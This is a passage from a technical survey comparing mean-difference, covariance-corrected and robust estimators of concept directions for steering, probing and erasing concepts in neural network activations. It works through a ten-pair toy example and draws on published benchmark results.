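*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) tested the distinction on image classifiers by inserting artificial concepts, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and measuring how each image's activation changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on all three datasets, the mean difference was closer to that change than the weights of a linear classifier were. The classifier separated the classes better, as the theory predicts. Rescaling the coordinates brought its weights closer to the measured change, but the mean difference was still closer. However, the paper defines the true direction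 as the change in activation, which is what the mean difference estimates. The result shows that classifier weights estimate this change poorly, but it does not show whether the change is the best vector for steering a language model.

### A worst-case guarantee

A second argument is that the mean difference is the safest steering direction when the labels may contain errors or the model may use a concept that merely correlates with the labelled one. Belrose proves this in a blog post for EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group.

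Suppose the model's own version of the concept is a linear score $\beta\cdot h + b$ with unknown weights $\beta$. Belrose assumes that this score predicts the researcher's labels better than any constant guess does, and calls such a score admissible. "Better" means a lower expected loss, for a loss function that is convex and never increases as the score moves towards the correct label. The usual losses for classifiers, including that of logistic regression, qualify. Steering along a unit vector $u$ changes the score by $u\cdot\beta$ per unit of strength. The theorem states that

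$$\frac{d_{\text{mean}}}{\lVert d_{\text{mean}}\rVert} = \underset{\lVert u\rVert=1}{\text{argmax}}\ \inf_{\beta\ \text{admissible}} u\cdot\beta .$$

In words, the mean difference maximizes the smallest change that steering could produce in any admissible score.

The proof first shows that $\beta\cdot d_{\text{mean}} > 0$ for every admissible score. Suppose instead that positive examples scored no higher on average than negative ones. Replacing every score with its class average cannot raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot raise it either, because this never lowers the positives' score or raises the negatives'. These replacements produce a constant guess at least as good as the original score, which contradicts the assumption that the score is admissible.

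Conversely, any $\beta$ with $\beta\cdot d_{\text{mean}} > 0$ becomes admissible with a suitable scale and offset. Steering along any direction other than the mean difference therefore lowers some admissible score. For example, if $d_{\text{mean}} = (1,0)$, a score with weights proportional to $(1, 3)$ is admissible. Steering along the mean difference raises this score, but steering along the discriminant direction $(1, -0.5)$ lowers it, because $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$.

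The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size. Some admissible scores barely respond to the mean difference, so the worst-case change is zero. The theorem also counts scores that depend heavily on coordinates unrelated to the labels as fully as any others, though such scores may be rare in trained models. If the model's score had the discriminant weights, steering along the discriminant direction would change it more than steering the same distance along the mean difference. The theorem applies to linear scores, but the later layers of a transformer are nonlinear.

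A follow-up post by EleutherAI extends the argument to erasure. When the researcher knows each example's label, the formula for a binary concept reduces to

$$h' = h - (y-\pi)\, d_{\text{mean}} ,$$

which moves both class averages to the overall average.

### Recovering a constant shift

Im and Li make a simpler argument for matched pairs. Suppose each positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector $v^*$. The mean of the differences is then exactly $v^*$, but their first principal component is undefined. The first principal component of the activations themselves is defined, but it follows whatever varies most in the data, perhaps the topic, and can be nearly perpendicular to $v^*$. A classifier trained by gradient descent starts close to $v^*$ but can drift away from it, especially with few examples.

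Real pairs don't all differ by the same vector. If $D = h^+ - h^-$ is the difference for a random pair, the average squared error of a single steering vector $v$ is

$$E\lVert D - v\rVert^2 = E\lVert D - E[D]\rVert^2 + \lVert E[D] - v\rVert^2 .$$

Only the last term depends on $v$, and it is zero when $v$ equals the mean difference.

Im and Li compared the methods on seven behaviours in a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference gave the target answer the highest probability for all seven. For refusal, that probability was 87.5%, compared with 79.2% for a classifier direction and 64.5% for the first principal component of the differences. The mean difference was also the most effective method for steering away from each of the seven behaviours.

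However, the comparison mixes the effects of direction and length. The principal components had length one and the classifier vector's length was based on the spread of the activations, while the mean difference kept its full length. All methods used multipliers of at most 3. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, Im and Li found that the classifier vector had nearly the same direction as the mean difference but was much shorter, and they attribute its weaker effect to its shorter length.

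Their other results are less favourable to the mean difference. In free text, it did best on four behaviours and the classifier on three, but the classifier's average effect over all seven was larger, at 1.65 points against 1.09 on GPT-4's ratings. On questions where the model already preferred the target answer, steering with the mean difference lowered that answer's probability for every behaviour, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while the classifier vector always raised it. A long vector that overshoots would produce this pattern, so the experiment is weak evidence about which direction is better.

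### Simplicity and benchmark results

The mean difference has no settings to tune, while a probe needs a regularization strength and the discriminant direction usually needs a ridge constant. The mean difference also requires far fewer estimates than the discriminant direction. For the 4,096 coordinates of LLaMA2-7B, it needs one average per coordinate in each class, while the discriminant direction also needs a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries. With matched pairs, the mean difference also cancels whatever the two texts in each pair have in common.

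The mean difference can also be very effective for steering. Fel and colleagues computed it from pairs of replies to a user who challenges a correct or incorrect answer. In one reply the model gives in, and in the other it keeps its answer. Steering a language model with this direction moved the share of answers it changed after a challenge anywhere between 0% and 90%, while a random direction lowered the share only to 43%. Mean differences estimated from other replies, including single answer letters, were less effective, so the choice of examples mattered.

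AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for detection and steering in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, is often cited in favour of the mean difference. The mean difference was among the best methods for detecting concepts, and clearly better than sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions without labels. For steering, prompting worked best and fine-tuning came second. AxBench therefore supports the mean difference as a baseline, but the method did best at detection, where the theory of filters and patterns predicts no advantage for it. One possible reason is that a filter is only optimal when its covariance estimate is accurate.

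*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, tested steering towards concepts with many possible values, such as animals, countries and days of the week. A language model rated the outputs for the concept, fluency and following instructions, and a fourth score measured how many different values appeared. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four and ranges from 0 to 2. On Gemma-3-1B, averaged over six concepts, the mean difference scored 1.04, compared with 0.98 for prompting and 0.68 for ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction for both steering and detection. But methods that move activations towards the concept's average activation, and then vary them along several directions, scored between 1.54 and 1.59.

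The results for days of the week show how much the ranking depends on the model:

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.98 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 0.73 |
| Several mean differences around the concept's average | 1.81 | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| Prompting | 0.86 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The third method takes the difference between the averages for each pair of values, such as Monday and Tuesday, and keeps the main directions among these differences. It also uses only averages, so the weak scores of the single mean difference aren't evidence against averaging itself. Appapogu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to starting from the concept's average activation. The test is also hard for a single direction, because it rewards variety and replaces part of the activation instead of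 adding to it. For concepts that are simply present or absent, the test provides little evidence about whether to correct the mean difference.

### Extreme values in a finite sample

The theoretical arguments concern the population mean difference, which a researcher with infinitely many examples would obtain. Even if this is the right target for steering, sample averages may estimate it poorly. In the earlier example with ten matched pairs, a single extreme value changed the estimate from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 10)$.

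The identity linking filters and patterns holds for any dataset, so it does not protect against error. Multiplying the sample's discriminant direction by the sample's total covariance gives a multiple of $(2, 10)$, which still contains the error.

Fel and colleagues' analysis helps to explain the sensitivity. With equally many examples in each class, they show that the mean difference is the unit direction $v$ that maximizes

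$$R^2(v)\,V(v) ,$$

where $R^2$ is the squared correlation between the score and the label, and $V$ is the variance of the score. The discriminant direction maximizes $R^2$ alone. Fel and colleagues regard the preference for variance as useful, since a model is likely to rely on directions along which its activations vary, and directions near the mean difference worked best in their vision experiment. But extreme values also create variance. In the ten-pair example, $R^2$ is 0.50 for the concept coordinate and only 0.05 for the irrelevant one. The irrelevant coordinate has about 240 times the variance, however, so it dominates the product.

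Squared error has the same weakness. The estimate $(2, 10)$ has an average squared error of 900 over the ten pairs, compared with 1,000 for the correct vector $(2, 0)$, even though the correct vector fits nine pairs exactly and the estimate fits none. Without squaring, the average distance is 10 for the correct vector and 18 for the estimate. Im and Li acknowledge that minimizing the average error guarantees nothing for individual examples and that outliers can cause failures.

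Belrose's guarantee applies only to the exact population direction. By the converse used in the proof, if the estimate has any error, steering with it would push some admissible scores the wrong way. A small error affects only scores whose weights are nearly perpendicular to the true mean difference. But the estimate $(2, 10)$ is 79 degrees off. Adding it to raise a model score with weights $(1, -0.3)$, just 17 degrees from the true direction, would instead lower the score by 1.

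## The case for correcting for covariance

The mean difference gives a gap of 2 the same weight on a coordinate that barely varies within each class as on one that varies by hundreds. Advocates of covariance correction argue that the gap should count for less on the more variable coordinate, where it could easily arise by chance and is therefore weak evidence of the concept. The correction also gives some automatic protection against extreme values, since a value that distorts a class average inflates the variance even more.

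### Weighting coordinates by their reliability

Suppose both classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with uncorrelated coordinates. Coordinate $i$ has variance $v_i$ within each class, and its class averages differ by $d_i$ and have the midpoint $m_i$. The log-odds that an activation $h$ is a positive example are then

$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid h)}{P(y=0\mid h)} = \sum_i \frac{d_i}{v_i}\,(h_i-m_i).$$

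The right weight for a coordinate is its gap divided by its variance. When the coordinates are correlated, the weights become $\Sigma_W^{-1}d_{\text{mean}}$, the discriminant direction.

In the earlier example with ten matched pairs, the extreme value gives the irrelevant coordinate a variance of 900 among the positive examples and 0 among the negative ones. The within-class covariance and the discriminant direction are

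$$\Sigma_W=\begin{pmatrix}1&5\\5&450\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_W^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}2\\10\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The correction removes the 79-degree error. The exact match with the concept axis is partly luck, but if the extreme value had occurred in a positive example with a concept value of 0 instead of 2, the corrected direction would be only 1.2 degrees off.

The same thing happens with other extreme values. If a value $M$ occurs in a share $p$ of the positive examples and in no negative ones, it shifts the mean difference by $pM$ but adds $p(1-p)M^2/2$ to the within-class variance. Ignoring correlations, an otherwise constant coordinate gets the weight

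$$\frac{pM}{p(1-p)M^2/2}=\frac{2}{(1-p)M}.$$

Doubling $M$ doubles the error in the mean difference but halves this weight.

The mean difference and the discriminant direction can diverge more when the within-class variance is more uneven across directions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) notes that they coincide when the variance is the same in every direction, and stay close when the ratio $\kappa$ of the largest variance to the smallest is bounded. In the worst case, their cosine similarity is $2\sqrt{\kappa}/(1+\kappa)$, which is 0.8 for $\kappa=4$ and 0.06 for $\kappa=1{,}000$. In the earlier LLaMA2-7B calculation, one coordinate had a variance of 64,700 and typical ones had 0.25, a ratio of more than 250,000, so the two directions could be almost perpendicular.

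### When there are too few examples

The discriminant direction requires the inverse of $\Sigma_W$, which often doesn't exist. Within each class, the deviations from the average sum to zero, so $n$ examples in two classes supply at most $n-2$ independent deviations. With 128 examples per class, $\Sigma_W$ has rank at most 254. Activations in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 coordinates, so the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 3,330 independent directions, and inverting the matrix would mean dividing by zero.

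Having somewhat more examples than coordinates is not enough either. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are twice as many examples as coordinates. In high dimensions, the estimated variances along the principal axes range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Inverting the estimated covariance matrix gives the directions with the smallest estimates about 12 times the weight they should have.

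With a ridge constant $\lambda$, the direction becomes

$$d_\lambda=(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

Along a principal axis with variance $v$, this divides the mean difference by $v+\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$ it gives the discriminant direction, if the inverse exists. As $\lambda$ grows, the differences between the variances matter less and less, and $d_\lambda$ turns towards the mean difference. The estimators are therefore two ends of one family, and $\lambda$ determines how large a variance must be before it counts against a direction. In the ten-pair example, $d_\lambda$ is proportional to $(850+2\lambda,\,10\lambda)$:

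| Ridge $\lambda$ | Direction | Angle from the concept axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0° |
| 1 | (1, 0.01) | 0.7° |
| 10 | (1, 0.11) | 6.6° |
| 100 | (1, 0.95) | 44° |
| 225.5 (average variance) | (1, 1.73) | 60° |
| 1,000 | (1, 3.51) | 74° |
| Very large | (1, 5) | 79° |

Scaling the ridge to the average variance can give an inaccurate direction when an extreme value inflates that average. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses a closely related method for language-model representations, mixing the estimated within-class covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix that has the same average variance. In the example, an equal mixture gives a direction 60 degrees off, and a mixture with only a tenth of the identity term is still 16 degrees off.

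Setting the ridge to the average variance causes a different problem when there are thousands of coordinates. In the LLaMA2-7B calculation, the average variance is about 21.5, but a typical coordinate has a variance of only 0.25. A ridge of 21.5 still divides the two massive coordinates by 1,000 to 3,000 times as much as the others. But it leaves the others almost uncorrected, because coordinates with variances of 0.1 and 1 would get nearly the same weight. A ridge based on the median variance would avoid this.

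A very small ridge can also fail. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, $d_\lambda$ tends towards the part of the mean difference in directions with zero estimated variance. All training examples in a class then get the same score, so the classes look perfectly separated. The estimated variance is zero only because the sample is small, and new examples will vary along those directions.

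This may explain a poor result for the discriminant direction. Pham and colleagues used 128 examples per class and a ridge of 0.0001 to estimate directions for one behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-27B. In both models, steering with the discriminant direction was less effective than steering with the mean difference. Ablating the mean difference at every token changed the behaviour in most test cases, while ablating the discriminant direction changed it in almost none. They suggest that a reliable covariance estimate would need many more examples. However, ablating the discriminant direction could fail even with a perfect estimate, because it generally leaves a difference between the class averages.

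### Standardizing, whitening and logistic regression

Standardizing is a simpler correction that subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its standard deviation. It needs only one variance per coordinate, so it works with few examples, but it ignores correlations. Full whitening removes the correlations as well:

$$z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average and $\Sigma$ the total covariance of all examples. The whitened activations have variance 1 in every direction.

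A mean difference computed after either step can be used as probe weights or as a displacement for steering, and the two convert back to the original coordinates differently. In the ten-pair example, the standard deviations over all 20 activations are 1.41 and 21.8, so the standardized mean difference is $(1.41, 0.46)$. Converting it as probe weights means dividing by the standard deviations again, which gives $(1, 0.021)$, only 1.2 degrees from the concept axis. Converting it as a displacement means multiplying by them, which returns the original mean difference, $(2, 10)$, so standardizing doesn't improve steering.

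The same holds for whitening. The whitened mean difference is $\Sigma^{-1/2}d_{\text{mean}}$. Converting it to probe weights gives $\Sigma^{-1}d_{\text{mean}}$, which points along the discriminant direction, but converting it to a displacement in the original activation space gives exactly $d_{\text{mean}}$. A researcher who whitens the activations, takes the mean difference and maps it back before steering therefore uses the same steering vector as without whitening.

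The repaired probe can still misrank examples with extreme values. Its weights, $(1, 0.021)$, are about one degree off the correct direction, which can matter when a coordinate takes values of 100. A new negative example at $(0, 100)$ scores 2.1, slightly more than an ordinary positive example at $(2, 0)$. If a tenth of new examples in each class had the extreme value, the AUROC would be 0.83, compared with 0.81 for the uncorrected direction and 0.875 for the correct one.

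Scaling also affects logistic regression, because of the penalty on large weights. A coordinate with large values can change the score with only a small weight, so using it costs little. With a very strong penalty, the direction of the weights approaches the mean difference, so a heavily regularized probe on raw activations inherits its errors. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, make the preference explicit by rewriting the penalty in whitened coordinates. If $u_j$ is the weight on the whitened coordinate for a principal axis with variance $v_j$, the penalty is proportional to

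$$\sum_j \frac{u_j^2}{v_j}.$$

A penalty on weight size favors high-variance principal axes, because a smaller weight on them produces the same variation in the output. Whitening removes this bias by making the variance $v_j$ along every axis equal to 1. Standardizing each coordinate removes it only partly, because when coordinates are correlated, some principal axes still have much more variance than others.

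Holstege and colleagues tested the effect on artificial data with 1,000 examples. One feature indicated the label. Another was about five times larger and matched the label in 90% of training examples but only half of test examples. Hundreds or thousands of other coordinates contained noise. Ordinary logistic regression relied heavily on the larger feature and failed on the test data. Whitening the data first gave nearly perfect accuracy when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples. With more noise coordinates, whitening was less accurate but still much better than ordinary logistic regression.

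Holstege and colleagues also derive the weights that a maximum-margin classifier approaches on whitened data when noise coordinates outnumber examples. With the variances and correlation used in the experiment, the misleading feature would contribute only about 2% as much to the score as the real one. But the weights on the noise coordinates grow without limit as the number of these coordinates approaches the number of examples. To reduce such problems, they use Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage estimate, which keeps the principal axes of the estimated covariance and adjusts the variance along each one.

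Whitening helped in this experiment because the misleading feature had a large variance. If the concept accounts for much of the variance, whitening removes a helpful bias toward high-variance directions. Holstege and colleagues cite Wadia and colleagues, who found that whitening can hurt generalization by discarding information about variances.

### Erasing a concept with LEACE

Unlike ordinary ablation, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023), uses the covariance. It whitens the activation, projects out the concept and maps the result back:

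$$h'=h-\Sigma^{1/2}P\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu).$$

For a concept that is present or absent, $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened mean difference. Multiplying out gives

$$h'=h-\frac{d_{\text{mean}}^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{d_{\text{mean}}^\top\Sigma^{-1}d_{\text{mean}}}\;d_{\text{mean}}.$$

The fraction is a discriminant score and the vector after it is the mean difference, so LEACE measures the concept with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern.

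LEACE makes the two class averages equal, as orthogonal projection along the mean difference does, so no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on any convex loss. But LEACE changes the activations less. Any eraser that equalizes the averages by subtracting a multiple of the mean difference must use a multiple that is, on average, exactly one larger for positive examples than for negative ones. Any further variation in that multiple changes activations without helping to remove the concept. LEACE sets the multiple using the discriminant score, which has the least variance for a given gap between the classes, so it gives the smallest average squared change.

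In the ten-pair example, the LEACE formula reduces to

$$(x_1,x_2)\mapsto(0,\;x_2-5x_1).$$

LEACE removes the concept coordinate completely, whereas projection along $(2, 10)$ left 96% of it in an ordinary positive example. Its average squared change is 52, compared with 461 for the orthogonal projection centred on the overall average. But LEACE also moves an ordinary positive example from $(2, 0)$ to $(0, -10)$, because it subtracts along a mean difference that still contains the outlier's error.

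The eraser fails badly on new data. If the extreme value is equally common in both classes, the true class averages differ only on the first coordinate. After erasure, they differ by 10 on the second coordinate instead, so a linear probe can still recover the concept.

The guarantee also doesn't cover AUROC, even on the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the class averages are equal, because AUROC depends on rankings. In the example, both classes average 5 on the second coordinate after erasure, but the positive average includes one example at 90. Ranking the training examples by the negative of that coordinate still gives an AUROC of 0.775. Class averages that are equal overall can also differ within subgroups, so *Erasing the Wrong Thing* studies erasers that equalize them separately for each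 value of a task label.

In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) compared LEACE with four other estimators on BERT, a text model, and HuBERT, a speech model. For each estimated subspace, which could be one direction or several, they trained one classifier on the subspace and another on what remained after removing it. They call the first classifier's accuracy retention and the second's leakage. A good estimate has high retention, and leakage no higher than chance. They used separate data to estimate the subspace, train the classifiers and test them. The table shows retention followed by leakage, in percent.

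| Estimator | Gender, BERT | Gender, fine-tuned BERT | Speech sounds, HuBERT | Speakers, HuBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 / 98.7 | 96.9 / 92.7 | 87.0 / 85.6 | 47.3 / 63.0 |
| Discriminant analysis | 99.3 / 99.0 | 95.9 / 94.1 | 82.5 / 86.0 | 48.8 / 63.6 |
| Principal components of class averages | 99.2 / 58.2 | 73.6 / 66.6 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.1 / 54.3 |
| Covariance with the label, no whitening | 99.1 / 58.6 | 72.9 / 67.8 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.0 / 54.4 |
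| LEACE | 99.3 / 58.6 | 95.9 / 68.5 | 82.6 / 29.6 | 48.9 / 54.4 |
| Guessing the most common class | 53.5 | 53.5 | 7.8 | 2.7 |

The results fit the formula closely. LEACE's retention was within 0.1 points of discriminant analysis's because both read the concept with the same filter. Its leakage was within 0.7 points of the method without whitening because both remove the differences between class averages. Correcting for covariance made the concept much easier to read in three of the four cases but hardly affected how much remained after erasure. Removing the directions found by logistic regression or discriminant analysis left most of the information in place.

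LEACE also leaked information on new data in every case. When Naowarat and colleagues estimated the speaker subspace on the same data that trained the classifier, leakage fell to 2.7%, which is no better than guessing. Estimating it from 1,172 other speakers instead of 40 reduced leakage only to 39.7%. The guarantee therefore applies to the sample used for estimation, and a good estimate of a complex concept may need a lot of data. These models encode text or speech and do not generate free text, so the comparison does not test how erasure affects generated text.

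### Using other concepts to identify irrelevant variation

Contrastive covariance steering uses covariance to correct a displacement directly. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, start from activations for several concepts. They subtract the average of all the class averages, $\mu_G$, and compute each class's scatter $S_c$, the average of $(h-\mu_G)(h-\mu_G)^\top$ over its examples. For a target concept $t$, with $N$ other classes, they form

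$$A_t=S_t-\frac{r}{N}\sum_{c\neq t}S_c .$$

$A_t$ is largest along directions in which the target class varies but the other classes, on average, do not. The constant $r$ sets the penalty for variation in those classes. The method keeps the top $k$ directions, often 32, and projects the displacement $\mu_t-\mu_G$ onto them. Variation in topic or style that all the concepts share should then disappear from the steering vector.

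In one test, Xenos and colleagues deliberately took about 90% of the examples from one topic. This reduced the unprojected displacement's steering score from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. The projected vector scored 0.543, close to the 0.583 they obtained by removing the known topic direction by hand. Projection reduced the vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction from 0.85 to 0.07.

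The method also scored higher than all six activation-based alternatives in each of 12 combinations of three models and four kinds of task. On AxBench, it improved on the mean difference by 0.36 to 0.47 points, or 75% to 151%. Prompting still scored higher on AxBench, at about 1.0, compared with the method's 0.78 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.84 in Gemma-2-9B. Part of the gain came from tuning $k$ and $r$ for each concept. Using fixed values lowered the AxBench scores by 0.14 to 0.19 points, but the method still beat the alternatives in 10 of the 12 combinations. Adding the projection to the ordinary mean difference raised its AxBench score by 0.28 to 0.36 points, so the benefit does not come only from measuring displacement from a different average.

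Xenos and colleagues thus provide good evidence that covariance can improve steering when it helps identify irrelevant variation. But their method does not protect against an extreme value that happens to occur only in the target class, because it favors directions along which that class varies. In the ten-pair example, with $k=1$ and $r=1$, it selects a direction 89 degrees from the concept axis, which is worse than the uncorrected mean difference. If extreme values are equally common in all classes and there are enough examples, their contributions to $A_t$ should largely cancel when $r=1$.

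### Robust estimates of covariance

One extreme value can distort the covariance even more than the average, which is an obvious objection to all these corrections. In the ten-pair example the distortion helped, because the affected coordinate was irrelevant. Suppose instead that this coordinate also separated the classes by 2 and had a variance of 1 without the extreme value. The correct direction would be $(1, 1)$. The extreme value would raise the gap to 12 and the variance to about 450. Dividing the gap by the variance would then give this coordinate a weight of only 0.03, compared with 2 for the first coordinate, and the estimated direction would be about 44 degrees off.

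Shrinkage, including the ridge, makes a covariance estimate more stable when data are scarce, but it doesn't solve this problem because it still gives every example full weight. Robust estimators reduce the weight of examples that don't fit the rest. The minimum covariance determinant, for instance, looks for a subset of the examples, usually at least half, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures the volume that the points fill, so the search tends to exclude distant points. The estimator then computes the average and covariance from that subset. If the subset has no more examples than the activations have coordinates, the determinant is zero for every subset of that size and can't be used to choose between them.

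Tyler's estimator keeps all the examples but reduces the influence of distant ones. For $n$ centred activations $x_i$ with $D$ coordinates, it solves

$$\hat\Sigma=\frac{D}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_ix_i^\top}{x_i^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}x_i}.$$

Making an activation 1,000 times longer multiplies the numerator and denominator of its term in Tyler's M-estimator by the same factor, so only its direction matters. The basic version needs more examples than coordinates, but regularized versions relax this requirement. *Efficient Estimation of Regularized Tyler's M-Estimator Using Approximate LOOCV* (2025) describes how to choose the regularization using approximate leave-one-out cross-validation.

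Ignoring length is not always enough. *Large Dimensional Analysis of Robust M-Estimators of Covariance with Outliers* (Morales-Jimenez, Couillet and McKay, 2015) finds that the weight robust estimators give an arbitrary outlier $a$ depends mainly on $a^\top C^{-1}a$, where $C$ is the covariance of the clean data. Outliers with a large value get little weight, but estimators similar to Tyler's can give extra weight to outliers with a small value. Huber's estimator is safer because it gives equal weight to all examples within a certain distance and less weight to those beyond it.

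This criterion should easily reject a rare massive activation. If a coordinate normally has a variance of 0.25, a value of 2,557 contributes about 26 million to $a^\top C^{-1}a$, while the total for an ordinary example in LLaMA2-7B would be about 4,096. But the analysis by Morales-Jimenez and colleagues assumes more clean examples than coordinates, and many studies of concept directions don't have that many.

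Shrinkage is already used on language-model representations, but there seems to be no well-known test of the minimum covariance determinant or Tyler's estimator for concept directions. Either could be tried after reducing the activations to fewer dimensions, though ordinary principal components would also align with the extreme values.

A robust covariance estimate can also make the direction worse if the mean difference is still computed from ordinary averages. In the ten-pair example, the inflated variance of 450 cancels the error of 10 in the mean difference. If a robust estimate excluded the outlier and set that variance to 1, with no correlation, the corrected direction would be $(2, 10)$ again. The averages therefore need to be robust too. The minimum covariance determinant achieves this if the averages are computed from the same subsets as the covariance. Dropping only the extreme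 example would give a mean difference of $(1.89, 0)$, which points exactly along the concept axis.

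## The case for limiting the influence of unusual examples

Changing a single value can move an average any distance. Advocates of robust statistics, the study of estimators that still work when some of the data are wrong, therefore argue for replacing the average. They prefer estimators that no single example can influence much, even if these are slightly less accurate on clean data.

### How far one example can move an estimate

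In the example with ten matched pairs, nine pairs have an activation difference of $(2, 0)$ and one has $(2, 100)$, so the mean difference is $(2, 10)$. If the tenth difference were $(-38, 0)$ instead, the mean would be $(-2, 0)$, which points in the opposite direction from the other nine differences.

The breakdown point measures how much bad data an estimator can tolerate. Let $T(X)$ be the estimate from a dataset $X$ of $n$ examples, and let $X'$ be any dataset that differs from $X$ in at most $m$ examples. The breakdown point is

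$$\max\left\{\frac{m}{n} : \sup_{X'}\lVert T(X')-T(X)\rVert < \infty\right\},$$

the largest share of examples that one can replace with arbitrary values without moving the estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2005) trace the concept to work by Frank Hampel in 1968. The mean has a breakdown point of 0. The median can tolerate arbitrary changes to four values out of ten, and its breakdown point approaches one half in large samples. As Loh (2025) notes in *Short course on robust statistics*, this is the highest possible value for any estimator that moves along with the data when every value shifts by the same amount.

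The breakdown point only distinguishes limited errors from unlimited ones. The influence function describes the effect of a small amount of contamination at a particular value $x$:

$$\text{IF}(x) = \lim_{t\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-t)F+t\,\delta_x\big)-T(F)}{t}.$$

Here $F$ is the distribution of the data and $\delta_x$ is the distribution that always gives $x$. For the mean, the influence is $x-\mu$, which grows without limit. For the median $m$, it is $\text{sign}(x-m)/(2f(m))$, where $f(m)$ is the data's density at the median. If the data follow a standard normal distribution, a value of 2,500 has an influence of 2,500 on the mean but only 1.25 on the median. However, on clean normal data, the median needs about 57% more examples to be as accurate as the mean.

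Deleting outliers before averaging can fail because extreme values inflate the standard deviation used to detect them. A common rule flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean. In a sample of ten, no value can be more than $9/\sqrt{10}$, or about 2.85, standard deviations from the mean, so the rule would miss the value of 100 and even a value of a million. Loh adds that several outliers can mask one another. Reliable detection therefore requires robust estimates of the centre and spread.

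### Estimators that treat each coordinate separately

The trimmed mean sorts the values of a coordinate, drops the $m$ smallest and $m$ largest, and averages the rest:

$$T_{\text{trim}}=\frac{1}{n-2m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{n-m}x_{(i)},$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value. The winsorized mean keeps all $n$ positions but replaces the $m$ smallest values with the next smallest and the $m$ largest with the next largest:

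$$T_{\text{wins}}=\frac{1}{n}\left(m\,x_{(m+1)}+\sum_{i=m+1}^{n-m}x_{(i)}+m\,x_{(n-m)}\right).$$

For the values 0, 1, 2, 6 and 100, the ordinary mean is 21.8. With $m=1$, the trimmed mean is the average of 1, 2 and 6, which is 3. The winsorized mean is the average of 1, 1, 2, 6 and 6, which is 3.2. Both estimators have a breakdown point of $m/n$. According to the textbook chapter *Robust estimators*, trimming 10% at each end increases the variance of the estimate by only about 6% on normal data. The trimmed mean is an unbiased estimate of the true mean when the distribution is symmetric, but it can be biased when the distribution is skewed.

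The coordinate-wise median takes trimming to its limit by keeping only the middle value of each coordinate, or the average of the two middle values.

Huber's estimator is a compromise between the mean and the median. It minimizes a cost that is quadratic for small deviations and linear for large ones:

$$\rho_c(z)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 z^2, & |z|\le c,\\ c|z|-\tfrac12c^2, & |z|>c.\end{cases}$$

The Huber estimator starts from the median $m$, gives each value $x_i$ the weight $\min(1,\,c/|x_i-m|)$, replaces $m$ with the weighted average, and repeats until $m$ stops changing. Values within $c$ of $m$ get full weight, and values beyond that get less weight the farther away they are. The result equals the average of the values after clipping them to the range from $m-c$ to $m+c$, so the method resembles winsorizing with limits based on distance instead of rank. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample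 Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that estimators of this kind have a breakdown point of one half.

Researchers usually set the cutoff $c$ as a multiple of a robust estimate of the spread, such as the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the values from their median). In the ten-pair example, the median absolute deviation is zero on the second coordinate because nine values are identical, so $c$ has to be chosen another way. With $c=1$, the estimated direction is $(2, 0.11)$, about 3 degrees off.

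Coordinate-wise estimators depend on the choice of axes. If you rotate the activations, take the median of each coordinate and rotate back, you generally get a different result than if you hadn't rotated them, whereas the mean stays the same. This is a drawback if concepts can lie along any direction. But massive activations occur in individual coordinates, where these estimators can isolate them.

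### Estimators that treat each example as a whole

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the examples:

$$m_{\text{geo}}=\arg\min_m\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert x_i-m\rVert .$$

The standard algorithm for finding the geometric median starts from a guess, weights each example by one over its distance from that guess, takes the weighted average as the new guess, and repeats. Rotating the data rotates the result by the same amount. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) reports a cosine similarity of 0.937 between the geometric-median and mean differences in Gemma 2 9B, an angle of about 20 degrees.

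Unlike the mean, nonlinear estimators can give different results when applied to each class separately than when applied to the paired differences. The geometric median of the ten differences is exactly $(2, 0)$, because nine of them equal that vector. The geometric median of the positive examples is $(0, 0)$, while every point between $(-2, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$ is a geometric median of the negative examples. Subtracting the class estimates could therefore give any vector from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 0)$.

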